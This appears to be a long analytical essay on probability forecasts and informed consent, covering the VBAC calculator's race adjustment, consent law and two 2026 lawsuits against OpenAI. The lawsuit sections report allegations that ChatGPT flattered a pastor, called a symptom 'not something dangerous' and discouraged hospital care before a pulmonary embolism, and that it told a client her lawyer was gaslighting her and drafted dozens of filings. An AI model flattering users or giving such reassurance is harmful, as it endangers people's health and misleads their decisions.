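A pregnant woman who has had a caesarean before can usually hear a forecast and decide for herself whether to schedule another or attempt a vaginal birth, which doctors call a trial of labour. The attempt ends in either a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) or an unplanned caesarean. According to *FIGO good practice recommendations for vaginal birth after cesarean section*, from the international federation of obstetricians, 60% to 80% of attempts succeed. The main danger is a tear in the womb, with a risk of about 0.3% to 0.7% after one caesarean with the usual low incision.

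Since 2007, many American clinicians have used an online calculator to adjust the general success rate for the individual patient. It is a regression model, a fixed formula fitted to records of past births, and not AI in the modern sense. But patients receive its forecast as a percentage, as they would from a newer system. Its developers removed two inputs in 2021, so researchers can compare what happened before and after the change.

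### How the birth calculator works

The calculator's data come from births between 1999 and 2002 at a group of American research hospitals, according to the MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* lists the original version's inputs as the patient's age, body mass index, history of vaginal births, reason for the earlier caesarean, and race and ethnicity. The race and ethnicity inputs were two yes-or-no questions, "African-American?" and "Hispanic?", according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio.

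A model of this kind adds up a weighted score and converts it into a probability p:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Each x is a characteristic of the patient and each β is its weight. Answering "yes" to a question multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every patient. *Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient, referred to as Beatriz, who had a Hispanic mother and a White father. Her predicted chance of success was 56% when she was entered as White and 40% when she was entered as Hispanic, so the Hispanic answer cut her odds roughly in half, from 1.27 to 0.67.

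Halving the odds lowers a 95% chance to about 90%, but a 75% chance to 60%. This is consistent with Rubashkin and colleagues' report that Black and Hispanic patients scored, on average, 5 to 15 points below White patients with identical clinical factors. One patient, Beatriz, had an obstetrician who encouraged her to identify as White because she looked White and would score higher. Beatriz was furious that a supposedly scientific result could depend on how she identified.

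The statistical argument for including race is that if groups differ in how often they succeed, leaving it out can make the forecast too high for one group and too low for another, even if race itself causes none of the difference. However, the outcome of a labour also depends on how clinicians treat the patient and when they decide to operate. If they operated sooner during Black patients' labours in 1999, fewer of those labours would have succeeded, and the formula would give Black patients lower forecasts twenty years later.

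According to *A successful vaginal birth after cesarean in a patient with uterine didelphys*, the current version of the MFMU Network's calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) uses age, height, weight, obstetric history, treated high blood pressure and whether the earlier caesarean followed a stalled labour, but not race or ethnicity. Munter, Martin and Stafford (2026), in *Development of an Updated Predictive Model for VBAC Success*, point out that it doesn't distinguish between types of stalled labour or cover patients with more than one previous caesarean. The MFMU Network warns against basing a decision on the calculator alone.

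### Calibration by group and at low scores

*Validation of a new calculator* compared both versions' predictions with the outcomes of 225 patients, 83 of whom were African American or Hispanic. For those 83, the original calculator predicted an average success rate of 60% and the new one predicted 69%, but 76% succeeded. A result that high would occur by chance only about once in 500 attempts if the true rate were 60%, but about once in ten if it were 69%, so the new calculator's error could easily be chance. The new calculator, which leaves out race and ethnicity, was also no worse at ranking patients, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.71 for the original.

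National figures complicate this picture. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, report the success rates after the revision, which the table sets beside the original calculator's adjustments:

| Group | Successful VBAC | Adjustment in the original calculator |
|---|---|---|
| White | 77.2% | None |
| Hispanic | 75.0% | About 5 to 15 points lower |
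| Asian | 71.0% | None |
| Black | 67.0% | About 5 to 15 points lower |

Hispanic patients succeeded almost as often as White patients, although the original calculator had greatly lowered their predicted chance of success. Asian patients succeeded less often than Hispanic patients, but the calculator made no adjustment for them. The success rate for Black patients was about ten percentage points below that for White patients, a gap within the range of the old adjustment. These raw rates don't account for differences in age, weight and history, so they can't show what the right adjustment would have been. But it's possible that a calculator without race is now too optimistic for some Black patients, who might then go through a long labour that ends in surgery. As Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, removing race doesn't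 make a model fair, and hospitals may still need to record race to check how well the model works for each group.

Evidence about patients with low scores is more mixed. *Factors obstetricians, family physicians and midwives consider when counselling women* cites studies in which the original calculator predicted well for patients with a high chance of success but underestimated the chances of patients with moderate or low scores. In *Validation of the MFMU Network VBAC Calculators at an Academic Institution*, however, patients with scores below 70% had an average predicted success rate of 58% and an actual rate of 59%. A second version, used when a patient arrives at the hospital to give birth, was too optimistic in that study. Among patients with high scores, it predicted a success rate of 96%, but the actual rate was 78%.

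Grouping everyone below 70% could also hide errors in predictions of 20% or 30%. Nobody learns how labour would have gone for patients who scheduled a caesarean. Those who attempted labour despite a low score may have had unusually favourable histories that the formula omits, so their success might make the calculator's estimates look more pessimistic than they were for low-scoring patients in general.

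### The case for a cutoff

Some hospitals offer a trial of labour only to patients above a certain score. They have a medical reason. Complications are least common after a successful VBAC and more common after an unplanned caesarean than after a planned one, according to *The effect of the use of a decision aid*. The risk of attempting labour therefore depends on the chance of success, p:

$$\text{risk of attempting labour} = p\,r_v + (1-p)\,r_u$$

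Here r_v is the complication rate after a VBAC and r_u the rate after an unplanned caesarean. With r_c for the rate after a planned caesarean, labour is the safer choice if

$$p > \frac{r_u - r_c}{r_u - r_v}$$

Suppose complication rates are 1% after a VBAC, 2% after a planned caesarean and 4% after an unplanned one. Attempting labour is then safer than a planned caesarean if the chance of a VBAC is above 67%. At a 60% chance, attempting labour would carry a 2.2% risk of complications, slightly more than a planned caesarean. At 76%, the risk would be about 1.7%, slightly less. An error as large as the original calculator's average for Black and Hispanic patients in the validation study could therefore make the safer option look riskier.

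The calculator's developers found that patients who attempted labour with scores below 60% had twice as many complications as those with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. Rubashkin and colleagues note that bioethicists and professional guidelines advise against restricting access on this basis, because the absolute risks are small and the choice depends on what the patient values. In the invented example, a planned caesarean avoids one complication in every 500 patients with a 60% chance. Some patients would accept that additional risk to avoid an operation.

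*Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that severe complications were more common after planned caesareans than after VBAC (vaginal birth after caesarean) among Black and Latinx patients, but about equally common among White patients. This suggests that one cutoff may not suit everyone, even with a perfectly calibrated score. It doesn't prove that attempting labour was safer for Black and Latinx patients, because VBAC includes only successful labours, and nobody can choose a successful labour in advance.

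### Effects on counselling and access

Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020, and recorded 14 of the patients' appointments. One clinician described a policy of performing a caesarean if the score was below 63% and offering a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) if it was above. If answering "yes" to a question on race or ethnicity halves the odds, that policy denies a VBAC to every patient who answers "yes" and whose score would otherwise have been between 63% and 77%. The clinician uses the wrong forecast to decide which options to authorise before the patient can weigh it, so the patient can consent only to the options that are left.

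Elsewhere, the score affected how clinicians talked about the options. Chloe, a Black patient with a score of 25%, asked about a vaginal birth after caesarean, and her obstetrician replied that they would schedule a caesarean. She had to press for the reasons before she learned that her weight, age and race had contributed to this answer. Justine, a White patient with a score of 77%, heard that her factors were in her favour, but chose a caesarean anyway.

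Other clinicians overrode the score. Destiny, a Black patient, had a score of 12%. Her obstetrician counselled her at length and defended the plan to a doubtful colleague, and she had her VBAC. Some clinicians stopped using the calculator because the score made no difference to patients who already had a strong preference. In a national survey of midwives that Rubashkin and colleagues cite, 40% said the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and another 21% reported cutoffs that prohibited or discouraged a VBAC.

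Rubashkin and colleagues conclude that the calculator led to fewer VBAC attempts among Black and Hispanic patients. Their interviews make it very plausible that this happened to some patients, but can't show how many. The study had no comparison group, and most of its data came from two sites without cutoffs.

Hikade and colleagues found that national rates of attempted labour and of VBAC did not change significantly after the revision, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Removing race and ethnicity may have made little visible difference because some clinicians had already started entering every patient as White or had stopped using the calculator. Others may have continued to use old scores or kept to their old habits. A national average could also hide an effect confined to hospitals with strict cutoffs. Still, the result is evidence that the race terms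 were not a major cause of the low national rate of attempts.

Randomised trials have tested forecasts as part of larger packages. UCSF planned an app that combined a VBAC prediction with exercises to help patients clarify their values. In the trial of the resulting tool, 43.3% of women who used it attempted labour, compared with 46.2% of those who received usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A cluster-randomized trial to reduce major perinatal morbidity* describes a Québec trial that gave hospitals the original calculator's formula, an exercise on patients' preferences and an ultrasound measure of the risk of rupture. 2 Minute Medicine's *Multifaceted intervention reduces perinatal morbidity without increasing cesarean rates* reports that a trial of this kind reduced serious complications without increasing caesareans. Neither trial isolated the effect of the forecast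 or its errors, but they suggest that a risk estimate needn't push patients towards surgery if clinicians use it alongside the patient's preferences.

### Forecasts before knee replacement and other operations

In a randomised trial published in 2021, Jayakumar and colleagues gave 129 adults with knee osteoarthritis either an AI decision aid or educational material. The aid combined education, questions about the patient's preferences and a personal estimate of the results of knee replacement. Patients who used it scored higher on a measure of decision quality and felt more involved in the decision, but the share who had a knee replacement did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial didn't separate the effect of the estimate from that of the aid's other parts, or compare correct estimates with wrong ones.

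Patients may have made up their minds before they hear a forecast. Gould, Dowsey and colleagues (2023), in *Patients' Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*, interviewed 20 people who had had a knee replacement in Melbourne, 11 of whom had had complications. By the time they saw a surgeon, the patients believed that surgery was their only option. They were open to AI as another source of information, and some thought it could help them persuade the surgeon, but they expected that nobody would use it to deny them treatment, whereas a cutoff on the birth calculator does deny treatment. The interviews took place after surgery and concerned a hypothetical tool, so they don't show how these patients would have reacted to a real forecast of a poor result.

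Ji and Wang (2026), in *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, argue that pregnant patients can treat a probability as a certainty, especially when it comes from a system that seems objective. They base this mainly on research into prenatal screening and acknowledge that there is almost no direct evidence on AI forecasts. If they are right, even a well-calibrated forecast of a 60% chance of success could lead a woman to decide as if labour were certain to fail.

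Models for other operations may also work better for some groups than for others. In *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, Ahmed (2026) reviews a study of 112,077 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Four models that predicted hospital readmission had significantly different error rates across racial groups. Ahmed warns that such differences don't prove that a model is miscalibrated or causes harm.

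A small example shows why. Suppose a hospital flags everyone with a risk of at least 10%, and its model gives each patient a correct risk of either 20% or 5%:

| Group | Patients at 20% | Patients at 5% | Complications among flagged patients | Complications among other patients | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| B | 40 | 160 | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The model misses a much larger share of complications in group B, even though every patient in both groups received a correct risk estimate. The estimate is what matters for consent, and the hospital can judge it only by checking calibration within each group. Such checks are uncommon. Of 103 machine-learning studies on care around surgery that Ahmed cites, only 14 validated their models at several outside centres.

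### Materiality

A patient who agreed to surgery based on a wrong forecast and suffered a complication would usually sue for negligence. English and American courts generally treat her consent as valid permission to operate if she understood in broad terms what the surgeon would do. They ask separately whether the surgeon informed her properly and, if not, whether the failure made a difference.

The American case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) concerned a 19-year-old who became paralysed after back surgery. His surgeon hadn't mentioned the roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. It refused to use doctors' customs as the standard for what patients should be told.

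The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a case about the choice between vaginal and caesarean birth. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her obstetrician hadn't told her of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would become stuck. They did, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would consider it significant. It said that materiality can't be reduced to percentages.

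Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 2% risk of permanent nerve damage when the true risk is 8%. The patient knew about the complication, so the question is whether the error in the estimate was material. It probably was under both rulings, because six more patients in every hundred would have permanent damage than the estimate implied. If the complication were a week of numbness, a reasonable patient might not care about the same error. Under *Montgomery*, the error would also matter if she had told the surgeon that she wouldn't accept a risk above 5%, however unusual that limit was.

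A doctor must also tell the patient about reasonable alternatives to an operation, so an inaccurate forecast for an alternative can mislead her when she decides whether to consent. A woman could argue this if she agreed to a caesarean after hearing that labour had a 60% chance of success, when the correct figure was 76%.

However, a surgeon isn't responsible for every wrong estimate of a material risk. The duty is to take reasonable care, and a surgeon who relied on a well-tested calculator with an undiscovered flaw may have met it. The patient's case is stronger if a published study had shown that the calculator underestimated the risk for people like her, or if the hospital should have noticed the problem in its own records. For example, if 200 patients were told their risk of nerve damage was 2%, the hospital would expect about four cases, but a true risk of 8% would lead to about 16.

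### Decision causation

The patient must also show that a correct forecast would have changed her decision. *Canterbury* uses an objective test, based on what a prudent person in her position would have decided if properly informed. English and Scottish courts use a subjective test, based on what the patient herself would have decided. In *Montgomery*, the court concluded that the patient would probably have chosen a caesarean.

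The two tests give different answers if the patient is more or less cautious than most. The table shows the results for the patient told 2% instead of 8%:

| Highest risk a reasonable patient would accept | Highest risk this patient would accept | Would a correct forecast have changed the decision? Objective test | Subjective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | No | Yes |
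| 5% | 10% | Yes | No |
| 10% | 10% | No | No |

The subjective test fits the purpose of consent better, because it protects an unusually cautious patient's right to refuse. The objective test could leave her without compensation for an operation she would never have accepted, or compensate a bold patient who would have gone ahead anyway.

In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that a surgeon was liable for not warning Carole Chester of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage from back surgery. She suffered the damage although he operated competently. If warned, she would have taken further advice and not had the operation that day, but she might have had it later, with the same risk. The majority's main reason was that the duty to warn would mean little if patients like her had no remedy.

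Under this ruling, the patient who was told her risk was 2% when it was actually 8% might win even if the correct figure would only have led her to seek a second opinion and postpone the operation. An operation a month later would have given her a 92% chance of avoiding the injury, so the wrong forecast did, in a sense, lead to it. But the forecast didn't increase her risk, which would have been 8% on either day. Lord Hoffmann, who dissented, compared such a patient to a gambler who hears the odds at roulette and comes back the following week. The majority's view seems to protect the patient's choice better than it explains what caused her injury.

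Statistics about other patients can show that a forecast changed decisions without helping any individual patient in court. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients agree to an operation when wrongly told the risk is 2%, and 60 agree when told the correct figure of 8%. If everyone who accepts the higher risk would also accept the lower one, the wrong figure changed the decisions of 30 of the 90 who agreed. Each of the 90 therefore has a one in three chance of having been affected. Civil courts require a chance of more than one in two, so with no other evidence all 90 would lose.

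Negligence law also provides no remedy for most patients misled by the forecast. If 100 patients who would have refused if told the risk was 8% had the operation, about 92 would escape nerve damage and normally have no claim, even though their consent was as badly informed as that of the eight who were injured.

### Hindsight

By the time of a trial, everyone knows that the patient suffered the complication. This can distort judgments about whether the risk was material, because an 8% risk seems more important to someone looking at a patient who can no longer walk properly. It can also make the original 2% estimate look obviously wrong, although a single injury is compatible with either figure.

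The subjective test is especially vulnerable to hindsight bias, because the main witness is an injured patient who may sincerely believe that she would have refused. The court in *Canterbury* chose the objective test partly for this reason. That test reduces the weight of her testimony, but the jurors who imagine a reasonable patient also know what happened. *Chester* could make the problem worse, because a patient can more easily believe that she would have waited a month than that she would have refused surgery altogether, and the surgeon would find the claim about waiting harder to disprove.

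Evidence from before the operation is more reliable because the outcome can't have influenced it. As with the families of comatose patients, the surgeon could ask the patient the highest risk she would accept before showing her the forecast, and record the answer. Her answer wouldn't be conclusive, since people can change their minds when a risk becomes concrete. Without such a record, a court could consider whether she had refused other treatments with similar risks, how much pain she was in and what alternatives she had.

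### Disclosing AI and giving a correct risk

A hospital can disclose its use of AI without giving a patient an accurate risk estimate, or the reverse, although discussions of AI and consent often treat these duties as one. If a patient's risk is 8%, a surgeon who tells her that "an AI calculated a 2% risk" has disclosed the AI but given her the wrong risk. If he tells her 8% without mentioning the software, she has the number she needs but may not know where it came from.

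For patients, the European Union's AI Act deals mostly with disclosure. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Santangelo and colleagues note that it has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers a hospital chatbot that talks to patients, but not a risk model that only the surgeon sees. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. This duty applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, so it doesn't generally cover a surgical risk calculator that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

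The Act's accuracy rules come closer to the duty to give a correct risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their instructions to state how accurate they are. For AI in medical devices, these requirements apply only from 2 August 2028, although those devices must already meet the EU's medical device rules. The accuracy figures go to the hospital, and the article doesn't specifically require calibrated probabilities. A system could therefore have a high accuracy figure and still estimate some patients' risk at 2% when it is really 8%.

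Italy's Law 132/2025 goes further on disclosure. Article 7 gives patients the right to know that AI is being used in their care, whether or not they interact with it. It also leaves the decision to the doctor and requires healthcare AI to be reliable and to be regularly checked and updated to reduce errors. An Italian patient therefore has a right to know that her surgeon is using an AI risk model, but the article doesn't give her a right to see the model's calibration record.

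A duty limited to "AI" also misses errors from simpler tools. It's debatable whether the Act's definition of an AI system covers a fixed regression formula like the birth calculator's, yet the formula's forecast could affect a patient's choice as much as a neural network's. Ordinary consent law doesn't have this gap, because a wrong risk estimate can be material whatever its source.

Patients may still have good reasons to want to know about the AI. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) recommends that surgeons explain the AI's role, how they check its output and whether bias could make its recommendation worse for the patient. Santangelo and colleagues think disclosure should depend on how much the AI influences care, and that patients should hear its estimate with the uncertainty and the clinician's own assessment. That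 would help the patient who was told 2% if her surgeon believed the risk was higher. Telling her only that the hospital uses AI wouldn't help her correct the number.

It's unclear whether any court has ruled on a case where a patient consented based on a wrong AI estimate. Santangelo and colleagues say there is little published evidence on AI-related litigation in obstetrics and gynaecology, and they use legal reasoning, not decided cases, to work out who would be liable. Hashimoto and colleagues expect surgeons to remain responsible for the final decision, but think developers could be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn, and hospitals for careless implementation. If a developer knew that its model understated a risk for some patients and didn't tell the hospital, the surgeon who passed on the 2% estimate might have taken reasonable care, and the patient's best claim could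 be against the developer.

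## Two lawsuits over decisions made on ChatGPT's advice

A surgeon can explain or question a risk estimate before a patient acts on it, but someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a legal dispute may act on the answer without speaking to a professional. Two American lawsuits filed in 2026 concern decisions allegedly made this way. Scott Winters, a pastor, says ChatGPT persuaded him to stay at home while blood clots formed in his lungs. Nippon Life, an insurer, says ChatGPT helped Graciela Dela Torre try to undo a settlement she had signed.

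Almost everything known about the two cases comes from the plaintiffs. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that Nippon's case was still pending in October 2026 and that OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss it. Winters sued in July 2026, and OpenAI's only known response has been statements to the press.

Winters did not seek care, and Dela Torre tried to take back consent she had already given, so neither was agreeing to something at the time. The test for a changed decision is still what each would have done without ChatGPT's answers, or with correct ones.

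### Winters v. OpenAI

Winters, now 55, became ill in 2022 and saw several doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed by his lawyers, he spent many hours researching the symptoms online. In 2024 he was diagnosed with a bacterial overgrowth in the small intestine and chronic prostatitis. That June he began using ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. When he asked about a numb thigh in October, it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say such reminders became rarer the more he used it.

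On 4 June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home and gave ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. It concluded that they were normal and ruled out several conditions, though it mentioned discussing others with a neurologist. Four days later he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Church staff called emergency medical personnel, who examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT told him to take it easy and said he would improve.

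ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and other body functions, and endorsed his plan to recover in a recliner. On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the distance back to his chair, and it explained how to get there but did not tell him to seek help.

The message about further episodes came a couple of weeks before the embolism. Winters's lawyers say it told him that his condition would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes. In the words they quote, ChatGPT made the narrower claim that he was "nowhere near the count or depth that leads to long-term total bedbound scenarios." A reader could accept that forecast about permanent disability and still see a doctor. But ChatGPT also wrote that resting in the recliner was protecting his future, and that claim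 turned out to be more dangerous.

Hours before he collapsed on 13 July, Winters told ChatGPT that his groin was tender. ChatGPT called it "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his earlier problems and "not something dangerous". He then developed chest pain and shortness of breath and called 911. Doctors found massive clots in both lungs and concluded that they had formed because he had moved so little. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

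ChatGPT gave no numerical probability, so its calibration can't be measured directly. "Very likely" might have been a fair description of groin tenderness in general. Suppose 95 of every 100 people with that symptom have something minor and five have a clot. "Very likely" would be accurate, but most people would want a doctor to rule out a 5% chance of a clot. "Not something dangerous" excludes that possibility. Winters was also at higher risk than most people because he had spent about five weeks mostly in a recliner. ChatGPT had the information to take this into account.

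### Whether Winters would have sought care

Winters's lawyers say the advice could have injured him in two ways. Staying in the recliner could have caused the clots, or staying away from doctors could have delayed the diagnosis. Which explanation is better depends on what caused his dizziness in June. His doctors thought smaller embolisms might have caused it.

| Cause of the dizziness in June | Possible effect of the recliner | Possible effect of not seeing a doctor |
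|---|---|---|
| Small clots in the lungs | More clots, on top of those he already had | Doctors missed the chance to treat him weeks earlier |
| Something else | The clots themselves | Doctors missed the chance to get him moving or prevent clots |

If small clots caused the first dizzy spell on 4 June, resting in the recliner can't have caused those clots, because Winters hadn't started resting there yet. Winters says in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. Both explanations could also be partly right, if he had early clots that grew worse as he rested.

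He felt dizzy and faint when he moved around the house, so he would have stayed fairly still whatever ChatGPT wrote. The emergency personnel had also told him he was stable, which gave him some reason to wait. But their assessment can't explain why he kept waiting for the next five weeks, particularly after he could no longer walk to the bathroom.

His earlier distrust of doctors might have kept him away from hospital whatever ChatGPT said, but he wasn't refusing medical care on principle. He had kept seeing doctors for two years until he got a diagnosis, and he called 911 when the pain became severe. His lawyers say he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain that he did not need professional help. If so, he had probably not made up his mind, and ChatGPT's answer could have affected his decision.

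Other people told him to go to the hospital. In June he wrote that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going. ChatGPT called his choice brave and said that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand it. His wife is a registered nurse, and his lawyers say his family urged him to seek care. This looks like automation bias, since he discounted contrary evidence. But he may have already decided to stay at home and used ChatGPT to defend that decision. He was already resisting church members' advice when he wrote the June message, but the message does not show whether earlier reassurance from ChatGPT was the reason.

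The effect of the error depends on what Winters would have done if ChatGPT had answered as a careful adviser would have in June. It would have been enough to say, "You can't walk across a room, so a doctor should examine you today," without diagnosing an embolism. Winters trusted ChatGPT more than the people around him, so he might well have followed this advice from it after ignoring similar advice from them. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT's answers probably affected at least some of his decisions to wait. It's unclear whether an earlier visit would have prevented the embolism, since a doctor who saw him in early June might have missed the clots too.

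Tech Justice Law argues that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in the injury. Under California law, a substantial factor needn't be the only cause, but something normally isn't one if the same harm would have happened without it. A jury could accept that the recliner, the emergency personnel and Winters's own choices all contributed and still find OpenAI liable. Some of the lawyers' claims fit his case badly. For instance, they accuse GPT-4o of encouraging delusional beliefs in a mental health crisis, which has little to do with a missed blood clot.

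### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) describes its earlier dispute with Dela Torre in its complaint against OpenAI. She had received disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow through her employer's insurance with Nippon. Nippon stopped paying in November 2021, and she sued a year later with the help of lawyers. In January 2024 she accepted a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to the dismissal of her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

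A year later, the following happened within about three weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Dela Torre writes to her lawyer that the settlement may have rested on errors or omissions and that she wants to challenge or reopen it |
| 7 January | The lawyer denies that there were errors and tells her that the case can't be reopened |
| On or after 7 January | She uploads his reply to ChatGPT and asks whether he is gaslighting her, that is, manipulating her into doubting herself. ChatGPT agrees that he is |
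| Afterwards | She dismisses her lawyers and asks ChatGPT how to undo the settlement |
| 22 January | She registers to represent herself and files a motion to reopen the case, which ChatGPT allegedly drafted |

The judge refused on 13 February, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The day before, she had sued two other companies, and on 10 March she added Nippon as a defendant in that case.

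Published accounts differ on how many documents she filed. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives at least 44 across both cases, and Kalish gives more than 60. The lists in Nippon's complaint add up to 88, not counting the pleadings that started and amended the second lawsuit. For the first case, Nippon lists 31 documents, consisting of the motion to reopen, 21 further motions, one subpoena, and eight notices and statements. For the second, it lists 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests for the court to accept certain facts without proof. One document appears in both of the second case's lists, so that case has 57. Nippon attributes all the filings to ChatGPT and puts its own costs at about $300,000.

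In its first alleged answer, ChatGPT judged the tone of a lawyer's letter and the motives behind it. Nippon doesn't allege that ChatGPT predicted success in court or gave any odds. But drafting a motion without warning that it will probably fail can suggest that it's worth filing. Nippon describes the conversations without quoting them, so it's unknown whether ChatGPT gave such a warning.

The legal advice had some basis in law. Federal Rule 60(b) lets courts reopen closed cases for a few reasons, including new evidence and misconduct by the opposing party, and the motion relied on both. But Dela Torre's main complaint was that her own lawyer, not the opposing party, had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. Both grounds also expire after one year, and she registered to represent herself two days before that deadline. An accurate forecast would have been that she could ask the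 court to reopen the case but was very unlikely to win.

### What ChatGPT could have changed for Dela Torre

Dela Torre wanted to reopen the settlement on 3 January, before the conversation that Nippon blames. ChatGPT therefore didn't create that wish, at least on Nippon's account. It may still have affected what she did about it, and the evidence differs from one step to the next:

| Step | Evidence that ChatGPT mattered | Evidence that she might have acted anyway |
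|---|---|---|
| Wanting to undo the settlement | None alleged | She told her lawyer first |
| Dismissing her lawyers | ChatGPT had just told her that one was manipulating her | He had refused to do what she wanted |
| Filing the motion | It supplied the arguments and a draft shortly before the deadline | Courts accept motions from people without lawyers, and she was determined |
| Filing dozens more documents | She had no legal training and said her hands were impaired | She was angry with Nippon and went on after the judge ruled against her |

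ChatGPT's effect is most plausible in the last row. Dela Torre might have filed the same motion without it, but it's hard to imagine her writing 88 documents. But that effect doesn't depend on a wrong forecast. A chatbot that correctly told her that each motion would probably fail, then drafted it on request, would have cost Nippon nearly as much.

By mid-February her lawyer and a judge had both given her correct assessments, and neither stopped her, so she might have ignored one from ChatGPT as well. But she had come to distrust her lawyer and later described ChatGPT in court as a tool made for people like her, so she might have given its opinion more weight. It is unclear from the complaint whether ChatGPT ever gave her a discouraging answer.

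Nippon weakens its own account of how ChatGPT misled her. To prove that she abused the legal process, it has to show an improper motive, so it argues that she acted from anger and not from a legal misunderstanding. It also has to show that ChatGPT influenced her in order to prove that OpenAI induced her to break the settlement. Both could be true if ChatGPT gave her the means to act on her anger. But the angrier she was, the less likely it is that better advice would have changed her decision.

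The court also isn't deciding whether Dela Torre herself was wronged, because she isn't a party and Nippon wants compensation for its own expenses. Nippon has to show that OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced her to break a contract, whereas a misinformed patient would have to prove decision causation. At this stage, the judge has to assume that Nippon's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so a ruling for either side wouldn't establish how ChatGPT affected Dela Torre's decisions.

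### OpenAI's defences

In the Nippon case, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't practise law because it isn't a person. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a tool that uses statistics to predict a suitable sequence of words. OpenAI also argues that such a tool can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or help someone abuse the courts, and that ChatGPT improves access to justice for people without lawyers. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

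Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its product. It claims that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also cites legal scholars who argue that AI agents behave in ways the law associates with intent, such as persisting and changing strategy. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough to show intent, which depends on whether the AI desired the outcome.

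Nippon has since cited OpenAI's report on how a swarm of its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The report is weak evidence about what ChatGPT intended, if it intended anything, because those agents were a different system from the chatbot Dela Torre used in early 2025.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal work while calling it a word predictor that can't give legal advice. The two positions are partly compatible, since a book of legal forms also helps people without intending anything. But ChatGPT, unlike a book, can respond to a lawyer's letter by telling the client that he is manipulating her. Kalish also notes that Nippon sued under an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law against corporations practising law seems to fit better. OpenAI could win on that point,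 or on intent, even if ChatGPT did change Dela Torre's decisions.

In the Winters case, OpenAI's spokesman told Quartz (2026) that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment. He said the terms of service address this. Under those terms, users should also not treat its output as a "sole source of truth", according to IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'*. OpenAI says newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs a doctor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, the company told Futurism that treating chatbots as the only factor in people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue.

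The last argument is OpenAI's best on causation, because Winters had a wife with medical training, a worried congregation and an examination by emergency personnel. The terms of service are less persuasive because a general warning applies equally to good and bad answers, so Winters couldn't have learned from it that this diagnosis was wrong. Participants in the city experiment received a much more specific warning about the AI's confidence, and it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. What the chatbot writes afterwards can also weaken a warning's effect, and Winters's lawyers say ChatGPT stopped repeating the advice to see a professional.

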